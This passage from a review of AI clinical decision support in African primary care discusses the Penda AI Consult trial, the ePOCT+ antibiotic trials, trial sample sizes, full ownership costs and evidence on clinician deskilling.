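A statistician randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to two groups. AI Consult commented on the notes of 52 officers, and the other 51 used the same electronic medical record with the tool switched off. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients. Research assistants phoned them 3 and 14 days after the visit without knowing which group each patient's officer was in. The trial lost contact with fewer than 1% of patients, whereas about 61% had not answered the follow-up call in the 2025 study by Korom and colleagues.

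The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. Two members of a panel of six Kenyan family physicians judged each reported event without knowing the officer's group, and a third settled disagreements.

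Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officers had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officers did not have it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of failure were about a quarter lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), but chance could easily explain the difference.

| Outcome | Without the tool | With the tool | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
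|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 2.0% | 2.2% | 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |
| Hospital admission or death | 17 patients | 14 patients | 0.77 (0.30 to 1.94) |
| Correct antibiotic decision for a patient with fever | 46% | 42% | 0.86 (0.48 to 1.55) |
| Treatment started after a new diagnosis of high blood pressure | 24% | 17% | 0.68 (0.37 to 1.23) |

Among patients with a fever of 38°C or more, officers prescribed antibiotics to 79% without the tool and 76% with it. Median patient satisfaction was 4 out of 5 in both groups.

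When the panel reviewed notes from 2,000 visits, officers with the tool had higher odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis (odds ratio 1.74, interval 1.28 to 2.36) and an appropriate treatment plan (1.71, interval 1.25 to 2.34). The panel also judged most of the tool's red alerts sound, but officers fully followed only about a fifth of them.

Using the model cost $0.04 per patient. Antibiotic spending was $0.15 per patient lower with the tool (interval $0.04 to $0.25). Officers prescribed antibiotics to patients with fever about as often with the tool as without it, so the savings probably came from choosing cheaper drugs. The researchers decided to compare drug costs only after the trial and examined several kinds of medicine, so this finding is less certain than its interval implies.

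### Why the raw and adjusted results disagree

The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, while the adjusted odds were lower. This can happen because the trial randomised officers, and the two groups of officers were spread unevenly across clinics. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of patients in the tool group and 9% in the other group, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 2% and 13%. If patients at some clinics are sicker, a group with more patients from those clinics will have more failures regardless of the tool's effect.

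In the invented example below, the tool cuts failures by a fifth at each of two clinics, but most patients in the tool group attend the clinic with sicker patients.

| Failures (invented figures) | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic X, sicker patients | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 72 of 3,000 (2.4%) |
| Clinic Y, healthier patients | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) |
| Both clinics | 60 of 4,000 (1.5%) | 80 of 4,000 (2.0%) |

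Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. The trial's analysis adjusted for the clinic and the officer, so it mostly compared patients within the same clinic, which makes the adjusted figure the better guide. Still, the result calls for caution because its direction depends on the method of analysis and the whole trial recorded only 196 failures.

The estimates favoured the tool in 14 of the 16 clinics, but this is weaker evidence than 14 separate confirmations would be. Each clinic had about 12 failures, so the statistical model relied heavily on the overall average when it estimated each clinic's effect.

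### Two readings of the result

One interpretation is that even a well-integrated tool did not improve patients' health. AI Consult ran inside the officers' usual record and left every decision to them, which is nearly everything Mathur and colleagues ask for. Yet the best estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more.

Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, says in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that much of primary care deals with illnesses that get better by themselves, so even much better decisions may change few outcomes. The examining physicians' ratings in Kano also fit this explanation.

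The other possible explanation is that the trial could not have detected a modest benefit. Fourteen days is too short to show the effect of treating high blood pressure or diabetes. Penda already audits its clinicians and gives them regular feedback, which leaves fewer errors for software to prevent. Officers in the two groups worked in the same clinics and could learn from each other. Korom and colleagues' study had also ended in the same network four days before the trial began, so some officers in the group without the tool may have been using it the week before and kept their habits.

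Both readings are partly right. The trial is good evidence against a large short-term benefit at Penda, but a small one remains possible. The tool's effect in a weaker clinic is harder to predict. Officers there may make more errors that the tool could catch, but they may also lack the electronic records, laboratory tests and medicines needed to act on its advice.

*Digital Health and Artificial Intelligence for Public Health Systems in Africa*, a review from November 2026, found no randomised evaluation in Africa showing that an AI tool had improved patients' health. The Blantyre trial got more people onto TB treatment and the Kilimanjaro trial got more people to an eye clinic, but neither showed that patients' health improved.

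### How many patients a trial needs

The number of patients needed in each group depends on the failure rate without the tool (p₁) and the rate the researchers hope to see with it (p₂):

patients per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 reflects the conventional 5% risk of finding a difference that isn't real and 80% chance of detecting a real one. To detect a fall from 2.0% to 1.7%, a study needs 7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0167) ÷ 0.003², or about 32,000 patients per group.

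That assumes patients' results are independent. Patients of the same officer tend to have similar results, so each additional one adds less information. Agweyu and colleagues allowed for this by multiplying their numbers by 1.5, and also allowed for losing 10% of patients. The last column below includes both adjustments.

| Fall in failure rate | Patients per group, if independent | Total for both groups, with allowances |
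|---|---|---|
| 2.0% to 1.0% | 2,300 | 7,700 |
| 2.0% to 1.5% | 10,800 | 36,000 |
| 2.0% to 1.7% | 32,000 | 106,000 |
| 2.0% to 1.8% | 73,000 | 244,000 |

The trial was designed for the scenario in the first row, with a target of 9,000 patients. Agweyu and colleagues write that treatment failures were rarer than they had anticipated, but their calculation assumed a 2% failure rate without the tool, and that is the rate they found. Their optimistic assumption was that a tool that comments on notes would halve treatment failures.

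Bilal Mateen, the trial's senior author, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. Enrolling them at the trial's pace would take more than three years, and Penda would probably have replaced the model by then.

Running the trial for longer would not have been enough. Multiplying the sample size by 1.5 to allow for about 90 patients per officer implies a correlation of roughly 0.006 between patients of the same officer. If that is right, 103 officers could not provide more information than about 18,000 independent patients, however many people they saw. Detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.7% requires about 63,000. A conventional trial would need roughly 1,200 officers seeing 90 patients each, far more than Penda employs.

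### A narrower tool for sick children

A trial can be much more informative when the tool has a narrower job. ePOCT+ is a tablet program that guides health workers through examining and treating a sick child. It is not ML, and *Digitalizing Clinical Guidelines* (Beynon, Guérin and colleagues) groups it with rule-based systems.

*A digital health algorithm to guide antibiotic prescription in pediatric outpatient care* (Tan, Kavishe and colleagues, 2023) describes the DYNAMIC trial of ePOCT+ in 40 government-run or government-designated primary care facilities in Tanzania. Twenty randomly chosen facilities received the program and the other 20 continued as usual. The trial included 44,306 consultations with children under 15 between December 2021 and October 2022.

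Facilities with ePOCT+ received much more than software. The package included:

- a finger-prick test for CRP, which helps to show whether a child is likely to need antibiotics
- a haemoglobin test for anaemia
- a pulse oximeter, a clip that measures oxygen in the blood
- training in how to use the program
- visits from a mentor every two to three months, with phone calls or group messages in between
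- figures that let staff compare their prescribing with other facilities

Staff prescribed antibiotics in 23.2% of consultations with ePOCT+ and 70.1% without it. By day 7, 3.7% of children in the ePOCT+ group and 3.8% of the others had not improved or had gone to hospital unexpectedly. The researchers had decided in advance to count ePOCT+ as safe if it could not plausibly raise this failure rate by more than 30%, and the upper end of the estimate was a 10% increase.

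Health workers did not use the program for about a quarter of the children at the ePOCT+ facilities. Some had to enter the same data in ePOCT+, an electronic record and a paper log, and Mathur and colleagues described similar double entry in Kenya. When Tan and colleagues assumed that every child with no recorded treatment had received an antibiotic, the estimated fall in antibiotic prescribing shrank from 46 to 34 percentage points. So the tool, with the help of tests and mentors, still greatly reduced prescribing even though it was poorly integrated with the clinics' records.

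| | AI Consult, Kenya | ePOCT+, Tanzania |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Large language model | Fixed rules |
| Patients | All ages, nearly all acute illnesses | Sick children under 15 |
| What clinics received | Comments in the existing EMR | Tablets, rules, tests, training and mentors |
| Antibiotics, with and without the tool | 76% and 79% of patients with fever | 23% and 70% of children |
| Treatment failure, with and without the tool | 2.2% and 2.0% by day 14 | 3.7% and 3.8% by day 7 |

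The comparison does not show that fixed rules are better than language models. Rule-based tools for children had little or no effect on antibiotic use in several earlier studies, including ones in Nigeria, Afghanistan and Burkina Faso. Tan and colleagues think the CRP test, wider coverage of illnesses and the mentoring may explain why their result differed. Clinical officers at Penda who read a comment advising against antibiotics had no new test to reassure them or their patients, and none of these trials has combined a language model with such a test.

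ePOCT+ also did not make children recover better. In a smaller trial of an earlier version, *A novel electronic algorithm using host biomarker point-of-care tests* reported 43% fewer treatment failures than with another electronic algorithm. That trial took place under closely controlled conditions in Dar es Salaam, and the improvement did not appear when ordinary facilities used the later version. The benefit of DYNAMIC was that far fewer children took drugs they probably did not need, which should slow the spread of resistant bacteria.

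### Choosing an outcome

*A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes a trade-off in choosing which outcomes to measure. Outcomes that a tool clearly influences, such as the quality of notes, may matter little to patients, while those that matter most, such as death, are rare in primary care and depend on many things besides the tool.

A useful compromise is to measure an outcome that matters to patients, happens often and can change soon after the visit. Antibiotic prescribing was such an outcome in DYNAMIC, where 70% of children were getting antibiotics. The AI Consult trial combined outcomes ranging from return visits to deaths into one measure. This gives more events to count, but if the tool prevents wrong prescriptions and has no effect on lingering coughs, counting the coughs makes its benefit harder to detect.

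When testing a tool that advises on every illness, it may be better to measure outcomes for a few common conditions chosen in advance. In the AI Consult trial, only 36 of 153 patients (24%) with newly diagnosed high blood pressure started treatment in the group without the tool. A trial designed to detect an increase to 35% would need about 240 such patients per group, before allowing for clustering.

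However, the denominator must not depend on the tool. If AI Consult leads officers to diagnose more mild cases, the share of diagnosed patients who start treatment may fall even though more people are treated. Researchers should count everyone whose measured blood pressure was high, whatever diagnosis the officer recorded. The trial had a similar problem with diabetes. Officers with the tool classified fewer patients as at risk, and the researchers suspect this is because the tool had already identified some patients as having the disease.

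Studies need to measure harm as well as benefit, because giving fewer antibiotics would be bad if more children stayed ill. Hospital admissions are harder to interpret, since a rise may mean that staff are recognising serious illness earlier or that more patients are getting worse. Tan and colleagues therefore separately counted later admissions that no clinician had arranged, and found 57 with ePOCT+ and 50 without it.

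| Tool | Main outcome | Check for harm |
|---|---|---|
| Software that scores X-rays for TB | People with TB who start treatment within eight weeks, among everyone eligible for screening | TB in a sample of people with low scores |
| Software that grades eye photographs | People needing eye treatment who receive it within a year | Eye disease in a sample of people sent home |
| Guidance on antibiotics for children | Children given antibiotics | Children still ill after a week, and unplanned admissions |
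| Language model that advises on all illnesses | Control of high blood pressure after six months, plus one or two other common conditions | Deaths, admissions and unnecessary tests or drugs |

### When a staggered rollout can replace a trial

A ministry that has decided to buy a tool can rarely install it everywhere at once, and it can use the delay to learn whether the tool works. In a stepped-wedge trial, researchers randomize the order in which clinics receive the tool, and each clinic provides comparison data until then.

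Suppose a ministry has 24 clinics and gives a tool to six more of them every two months. It can compare each clinic's results before and after the clinic gets the tool, which removes the effect of the lasting differences between clinics that complicated the Penda trial. It can also compare clinics that have the tool with those still waiting in the same month. This second comparison is essential because a clinic that received the tool just before malaria season would otherwise appear to have worsened.

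This design can replace an ordinary trial if staff everywhere already record the outcome in the same way, the outcome appears within weeks, earlier studies give no reason to fear serious harm, and the ministry is willing to stop the rollout if the results are bad. It is a poor choice for rare outcomes, which still require very large numbers of patients, and for slow ones such as blindness, because every clinic will have the tool before the results are known.

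In *Effectiveness of a digital clinical decision support algorithm for guiding antibiotic prescribing*, Kulinkina, Rwandarwacu and colleagues (2026) introduced ePOCT+ at 16 health centres in Rwanda, and at another 16 five months later. They divided the centres by geography, not at random, while trying to balance patient numbers and equipment. Antibiotic prescribing was 70.5% under usual care and 24.5% in the first group with the tool, and it fell to 27.5% in the second group once it had the tool. A change that large in both groups is convincing even without randomisation.

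The hospital data are much harder to interpret. Admissions two or more days after the visit were about twice as common in the first group as in the second group before the second group had the tool (0.74% and 0.39%). Kulinkina and colleagues suggest that the first group's patients were sicker from the start, since admissions did not rise significantly when the second group received the tool. But the estimate for the second group was also an increase, with a relative risk of 1.66 (interval 0.97 to 2.82). Random assignment would have made it easier to tell whether the tool, the patients or chance was responsible. The randomised trial in Tanzania is more reassuring, although it was also small for such rare events.

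A staggered trial can also take a long time to start. *AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Interpretation in Resource-Limited Settings* describes such a trial in Brazil, which tests LuAna, a tool developed in the public sector to help general practitioners read chest X-rays. The researchers activated the trial in October 2024, but 13 months later only 3 of the 13 centres were ready to enrol patients. They began collecting data in January 2026 and expect to report by January 2027.

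### What a tool costs in full

The $0.04 per patient at Penda covers only the use of the model. Agweyu and colleagues note that the saving on antibiotics was larger, but that counting the total cost of ownership may change the balance. Penda had already paid for most of what the tool needs. IFC, the arm of the World Bank Group that invests in private companies, reports that Penda spent $250,000 on its electronic record system and $30,000 on launching its earlier decision support and training staff to use it.

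The table below gives an estimated yearly budget for a network that uses the tool in 240,000 visits a year, about as many as Penda has. The first three rows use the published figures and spread the one-off costs over five years. The figures in the other rows are invented.

| Item | Cost per year (US$) |
|---|---|
| Use of the model, at $0.04 per visit | 9,600 |
| Electronic record system | 50,000 |
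| Launch and first training | 6,000 |
| Computers, batteries and repairs | 10,000 |
| Internet connection | 12,000 |
| Technical support | 15,000 |
| Supervision and coaching | 20,000 |
| Testing after each model update | 8,000 |
| Total | 130,600 |

The total is about $0.54 per visit, and the model accounts for 7% of it. The antibiotic saving would be $36,000 a year, which is nearly four times the cost of the model but just over a quarter of the total cost. A network that already has electronic records can leave out their cost, which lowers the total to $0.34 per visit. A network still working on paper should include it, though the records would also help with billing, stock and follow-up.

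The cost per cure or avoided treatment failure depends mostly on the size of the tool's effect, which is the least certain figure in the calculation. The network in the example spends $94,600 a year after subtracting its savings on antibiotics. If the tool prevents five treatment failures per 1,000 visits, the trial's best estimate, each avoided failure costs about $79. If it prevents one per 1,000, the cost is about $394. If it prevents none, the only benefit is better notes.

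Small clinics pay more per patient because most of these costs are fixed. With 60,000 visits instead of 240,000 and the same fixed costs, the example network would spend about $2.06 per visit. Costs also vary widely between real programmes. *Costs of testing sick children in primary care with pulse oximetry* covers four countries, some of which combined the oximeters with electronic guidance. The net cost per 100 children ranged from $16.62 in Kenyan health centres to $70.51 in Tanzanian dispensaries and $385.45 in small Senegalese health posts. The type of training and the number of sick children seen explained much of the variation.

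Published costs per patient need checking too. *Development and Pilot Implementation of Neotree, a Digital Quality Improvement Tool* cites a decision tool for maternity care in Ghana that cost $17,129, or $3 per antenatal consultation and $20 per woman in labour. Each figure seems to come from dividing the whole cost by only one kind of patient. Dividing it by all 6,467 consultations and labour patients gives about $2.65 each.

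*From surveillance to intelligence*, a review of ML for tracking drug-resistant infections, reports that the larger and more frequent costs usually come after deployment, because a model's accuracy declines as diseases, prescribing and data systems change. One laboratory classifier that was not retrained became less accurate within 18 months. A clinic that rents a language model avoids retraining it, but must check its advice again whenever the supplier changes the model. After an update to a TB image reader, the clinic must repeat the silent run and perhaps set a new threshold.

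Evidence from rich countries is of limited use for budgeting in LMICs. *Current challenges for global equity related to the implementation of artificial intelligence* cites one health system that estimated a five-year cost of $1.7 million for four tools, or $425,000 each, which it expected to recover through additional procedures. A public clinic that charges patients little or nothing has no such income. *Systematic review of cost effectiveness and budget impact of artificial intelligence* lists the costs of buying, integrating and maintaining a tool, and indirect costs such as lost working time. A buyer in an LMIC should also budget for treating the additional patients the tool finds.

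The last comparison is with other uses of the same money. The $94,600 in the example could instead pay for CRP tests, mentors' visits or text reminders to patients. To find out which helps most, a ministry could give the tool to some clinics and one of these alternatives to others, at the same cost per visit, and count the same outcome in both groups.

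## Testing whether health workers gain or lose skill

A tool can improve patients' results for years while the health workers who use it become worse at working without it. Outcome measures and budgets would not show this, because they cover care given with the tool. Mathur and colleagues raised a concern about lost capacity in 2020, and researchers have since tested part of it, mostly in rich countries and mostly in colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the large bowel with a camera.

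### Three losses that need different tests

Deskilling is the loss of a skill someone once had. In *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling*, Oettl, Pruneski and colleagues (2026) describe never-skilling, in which a tool arrives so early in training that the trainee never acquires the skill. They think never-skilling is the greater long-term threat to medical education. A health system can also lose its capacity for training, supervision and maintenance, even if no current worker has lost skill. In *Deskilling dilemma*, El Tarhouny and Farghaly (2026) include weaker teamwork and reduced training capacity among the possible harms to institutions.

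| Loss | Who or what it affects | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Deskilling | Experienced workers | Their unaided performance before and after the tool arrives |
| Never-skilling | Trainees and new staff | Their unaided performance, compared with that of earlier trainees at the same stage |
| Lost capacity | The health system | Training posts, supervisors and repair technicians, counted every year |

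The difference between the first two rows matters because of staff turnover. If a quarter of a clinic's staff leave and are replaced each year, then four years after the tool is introduced, only about a third of the posts are held by people who worked there before it. A study that followed those people might find no deskilling, even though most of the clinic's staff had never learned to work without the tool.

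*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes another risk, mis-skilling, in which clinicians pick up wrong habits from a tool's errors. In Kano, about a third of the LLM's recommendations would have moved the health worker's plan further from the physician's, so a worker who learned from all of them would have learned some bad practices as well as good ones.

### Why skill might decline

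The simplest way health workers could lose skill is through lack of practice. When software does part of a job, people do that part less often and get fewer chances to correct their own mistakes. Germenis (2026), in *Ontological deskilling*, groups this explanation with two others, in which clinicians come to trust the machine too much or end up merely approving its output.

Relying on an AI tool can hurt a decision immediately. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. These readers were reacting to bad advice and had not lost any skill, but a reader who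 gets used to waiting for a prompt may search less carefully when there isn't one.

Experiments outside medicine suggest that loss of skill can begin within a single session. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people who had AI help with the first 12 problems did better than the control group on those problems. When the researchers removed the help, the same people solved fewer problems than the controls and skipped more. The researchers acknowledge a flaw in the comparison. They excluded people who could not do basic fractions, but participants with AI could use it to pass that check, so weaker participants may have stayed in the AI group. An effect that appears minutes after the help stops also can't show what happens to the skills of a nurse with ten years of practice.

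Fewer training posts could do more damage than either of these and be harder to notice. In the Kilimanjaro eye programme, a doctor training in ophthalmology graded the photographs. If software took over all the grading, the hospital would save that doctor's time, but the next trainee would see far fewer diseased retinas. A ministry might also fund fewer radiology posts once it owns CAD. None of the studies below counted posts, so this mechanism remains a plausible guess.

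### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from a study of four endoscopy centres in Poland. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues published it in 2025, and Zhou (2025) summarises it in detail in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. The doctors were looking for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks suspicious areas on the screen during the examination. After that, whether doctors used the software depended on the appointment date, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others.

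The researchers looked only at examinations done without AI, comparing 795 from the three months before the software arrived with 648 from the three months after. Nineteen doctors performed all 1,443. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 28 years of experience.

| Examinations without AI | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Found at least one adenoma or cancer | 28.4% | 22.4% |
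| Adenomas found per examination | 0.54 | 0.43 (could be chance) |
| Advanced adenomas found per examination | 0.062 | 0.063 |
| Cancers found | 6 | 8 (could be chance) |

The detection rate in the first row fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the earlier rate had held, the doctors would have found an adenoma in about 184 of the 648 later patients, but they found one in 145. After adjustment for patients' age, sex and other factors, the odds of finding an adenoma were still about 31% lower. The Hospitalist reports that detection fell in all four centres, though by very different amounts.

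One objection is that the number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change, which *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) finds hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. This seems too strong, because large growths are easier to see and a less attentive doctor would probably miss small ones first. The rates also imply only about 50 advanced adenomas before and 40 after, too few to detect a modest change.

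A more serious problem is that the patients in the two periods may not be comparable. Some differences work against the critics. The share of women fell from 62% to 55%, which should have raised detection because men are more likely to have adenomas. But Zhou notes that it isn't clear whether all the later patients examined without AI were randomly assigned to that group. If doctors chose AI for some higher-risk patients, there would have been fewer adenomas to find in the rest. The study also did not report how long doctors spent looking while they withdrew the camera. Doctors hurrying through a busy winter would have found fewer adenomas without having lost any skill.

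The setting limits how far the result applies elsewhere, since Poland is a high-income country, three months is short, and the doctors were veterans doing one visual task. The cause is uncertain even in Poland. Romańczyk told Fortune (2025) that the result surprised him and suggested over-reliance as part of the explanation. According to Scientific American, the researchers also wrote that constant use of such tools can leave clinicians less motivated and less focused without them. Clinicians affected this way would still have the skill but apply it less carefully, which good management might fix faster than retraining.

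### Norway and Japan

Sánchez searched four databases in July and August 2026 and found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, the Polish one, which he treats as an early signal. He selected studies alone and by judgement, so he could easily have missed some, and the review does not cover two other relevant studies.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies between 2021 and 2025. Each endoscopist worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. Mori had also worked on the Polish study.

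| Examinations that found a polyp of 5 mm or more | Before the software | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The software helped the inexperienced group while it was on. After it was removed, neither group differed significantly from its baseline. The experienced group's odds ratio was 0.93 (interval 0.76 to 1.12), without adjustment for differences between patients. This is compatible with a true rate between about 23% and 31%. A lasting loss as large as the Polish one therefore looks unlikely, but a loss of three or four percentage points would fit the data.

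The result for the inexperienced group is weaker. Pedersen and colleagues calculated that they needed 688 examinations per phase to detect a change from 30% to 35%, but the standard formula gives about 1,370. The inexperienced group did 678 in the first phase and 476 in the last, when three members did 25 or fewer each. The group also had about a year and a half more practice by then, which could have hidden some loss of skill caused by the software.

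Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other days when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. The Japanese evidence doesn't quite fit this explanation. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) covers a hospital that put the software in half of its endoscopy rooms from 2021 to 2023, so its doctors also worked both with and without it during the same period. Across 4,712 matched examinations, detection in the rooms without software did not decline over the three years. Fifty-three endoscopists took part, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). Those who had been good at finding adenomas kept improving without the software, and the others did not change significantly. The study covered only one hospital and did not use random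 assignment, and three more years of experience could again have masked a small loss.

Of the three colonoscopy studies, all from high-income countries, one found a fall in skill and two did not. Together they make a large and permanent loss among experienced specialists doubtful, but they provide very little evidence about a clinical officer who uses an LLM for every kind of illness. Sánchez also searched in Spanish and Portuguese and found no eligible study from Latin America. At Penda in Kenya, officers with AI Consult wrote better first drafts as the months passed, which suggests they were learning, but they may partly have learned what to type.

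### When people learn from the software

Oettl and colleagues argue the opposite, that a clinician who must review, confirm or override each suggestion learns a little each time. They think worries about deskilling are legitimate only when a machine does a whole task by itself. The Polish software only assisted, so if the study's result is even partly real, deskilling can start before that point. One of their main examples is also about performance with the tool on. Radiology residents who used AI to score lung disease on X-rays made fewer errors and agreed with each other 22% more. That is useful for patients, but it does not show what the residents could do afterwards on their own.

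Better evidence comes from studies that tested learners after training or between rounds of feedback:

- Twelve radiology residents learned to classify breast ultrasound images by self-study, with computer-aided diagnosis, or from an expert. They later scored 38, 52 and 54 on average, according to *Artificial intelligence in radiology education*.
- Medical students interviewed four simulated patients, and some got feedback from ChatGPT on each attempt. By the end they scored 3.6 for clinical decision-making and the control group scored 3.0, as *Large language models improve clinical decision making of medical students* reports. The p-value was 0.049, so chance could nearly explain the gap.
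- Surgical trainees practised stitching a kidney wound with a robot while AI showed them an expert's path. In *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance*, they stayed ahead of the control group in three sessions without guidance and were better on six measures at the final one.

These studies are small, and a group of about four residents is weak evidence. In all of them, the software acted as a teacher during practice, and no patient's care depended on the result. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) summarises a randomised trial in high-school mathematics that compared unrestricted AI with an AI tutor that supported students step by step. Students with unrestricted AI did better than the control group in practice but worse when they then had to work unaided. The tutor largely avoided this harm.

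### Midwives, nurses and guided ultrasound

Another argument for the opposite case is that people cannot lose a skill they never had. Midwives provide most antenatal care in Zambia, and few of them perform ultrasound, although they have asked for training in it, according to *A pilot study to implement artificial intelligence-enabled, point-of-care obstetric ultrasound*. WHO recommends a scan before 24 weeks, mainly to date the pregnancy and to detect twins and some abnormalities. New software can estimate the age of the fetus without an expert to take the measurements, according to *Formative research to optimize pre-eclampsia risk-screening and prevention (PEARLS)*. A Zambian midwife who has never performed ultrasound loses no ultrasound skill by using this software, and she can offer women a service they did not have before.

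She gains an ability that depends on the device, which is different from learning ultrasound. The difference matters because midwives can learn to scan. *AI-enabled obstetric point-of-care ultrasound as an emerging technology* cites a systematic review of training programmes in several African countries, which found that midwives used ultrasound successfully and could accurately diagnose twins and babies lying the wrong way round. Some changed their referral decisions as a result.

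Gaining real skill takes a lot of time. In northern Uganda, five nurses learned to use handheld ultrasound to screen schoolchildren for rheumatic heart disease, which damages the heart valves. *Operational performance of the 2023 World Heart Federation screening criteria* reports that they trained full-time for two months, or about 350 hours each, first at the national heart institute and then in the regions. The best argument for guidance software is that few clinics can release a nurse for that long.

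Several trials have shown that software guidance helps beginners while they scan. In *Limited echocardiogram acquisition by novice clinicians aided with deep learning*, a randomised trial, novices with the software took better heart images in less time than novices without it. But when Lenning, Garrison and colleagues (2026) tested 14 novices and 10 more experienced residents on one view of the heart, only the experienced group got better images (*Artificial Intelligence Improves Apical Four-Chamber Window Quality in Experienced but Not Novice Users*). *Beyond Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, a review, notes that most such studies judge whether images are adequate after brief training. Adding one session with the guidance switched off would show, with little extra effort, whether the beginners had learned to scan.

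### How to test for a change in skill

A clinic network can find out what has happened to its own staff, provided it starts before the tool arrives.

1. Measure unaided work first. The silent run that checks a tool's accuracy also gives this baseline.
2. After the launch, switch the tool off on days chosen at random in advance, and measure the same outcome against the same reference.
3. Keep the software running silently on those days. A second clinician can then check anyone it flags before the patient leaves, so the test does not cost patients the tool's protection.
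4. Compare with clinics still waiting for the tool. The Polish study had no such group and so could not separate the software's effect from the season's.
5. Test newly hired staff separately from those who worked there before.

The formula for patients per group also gives the number of unaided cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28% to 22%, about the size of the Polish one, a study needs roughly 815 unaided cases in each period. It needs more if the tool affects some clinicians more than others, for example if the average fall is six points but clinicians' true changes have a standard deviation of five points, so that about two-thirds of them are within five points of the average.

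| Clinicians in the study | Unaided cases needed in each period |
|---|---|
| 40 | about 940 |
| 20 | about 1,120 |
| 10 | about 1,790 |
| 5 | no number is enough |

Adding clinicians therefore helps more than adding cases. The method is also unsuitable for judging individuals, because with 100 cases in each period, a clinician's rate could move by 12 points through luck alone. In Norway, results worsened for three experienced endoscopists and improved for three, which is what chance would produce if nobody's skill had changed.

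Testing readers on days without the tool takes too many patients when the disease is rare. Detecting a fall in an X-ray reader's sensitivity for TB from 85% to 75% takes about 250 people with TB in each period, or more than 12,000 films per period at 2% prevalence. It is easier to give ten readers the same 60 stored X-rays, 30 of them from people with confirmed TB, before the tool arrives and again a year later. But people concentrate more in an exam than on a busy morning, so this test measures what readers can do and may miss a decline in their everyday work. If the Polish doctors had become less attentive but no less able, only testing on days without the tool would have detected the change.

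### Designs that may protect skill

Mori told Scientific American that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now". Several proposals exist, with uneven evidence.

| Design | Why it might help | What researchers have tested |
|---|---|---|
| The clinician commits to an answer before seeing the advice | The clinician still practises the whole decision | Health workers in Kano worked this way, but nobody tested their skill afterwards |
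| The tool gives hints instead of answers | The learner does the reasoning | It largely prevented harm in high-school mathematics |
| The tool explains its advice | The clinician can check it and may learn from it | Explanations can raise trust without helping people to spot errors |
| Audit with feedback | Clinicians see their own results and their colleagues' | Coaching at Penda and mentoring in Tanzania came with better care or better use of the tool, measured with the tool on |
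| Training in the limits of AI | Clinicians learn when to doubt the tool | Trained doctors still reasoned worse after wrong advice |
| Practice sessions without digital aids | Skills stay in use | A proposal, with no trial among these studies |

The fifth row refers to a trial that Sánchez describes, in which all 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of AI training. Doctors who received LLM advice containing deliberate errors reasoned less accurately than those who received sound advice. Because every doctor had the training, the trial can't show how much worse untrained doctors would have done.

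Committing first is the most attractive option for an advisory tool. It adds little work, because the clinician has to write a plan anyway, and it leaves a record of unaided judgement that a supervisor can follow over time. However, a clinician who knows that a check is coming may take less care over the first draft, which would make the record less reliable. Committing first also doesn't suit a TB programme with nobody to read the films, because there is no first answer to commit to. El Tarhouny and Farghaly's practice sessions are easy to combine with the test days described above, so that one day a month without the tool both measures and maintains skill.

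A real loss of skill may be worth accepting while the tool works. Zhou cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients with the software and 36.7% without it, a gain of eight points. If the same doctors lost six points in their unaided work, they would still find adenomas in more patients overall unless the software was off for more than 57% of them. The figures come from different hospitals, and routine practice has often shown smaller gains. Zhou's own unit found no benefit in a three-month trial and stopped using the software. Still, the calculation suggests that deskilling mostly harms patients who come after the tool has gone.

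### When the power, the subscription or the grant ends

Tools in LMICs often stop working. The Zambian protocol lists unstable electricity, heat-damaged ultrasound probes and high staff turnover among the obstacles to scanning, and the PEARLS protocol adds poor maintenance and repair. Funding can also end. Agweyu and colleagues note that many governments face tight budgets and declining donor support. At Penda, savings on antibiotics exceeded the model's fee, so a clinic chain might keep paying the fee itself, but it could still lose the coaches, technicians or computers that a donor had paid for.

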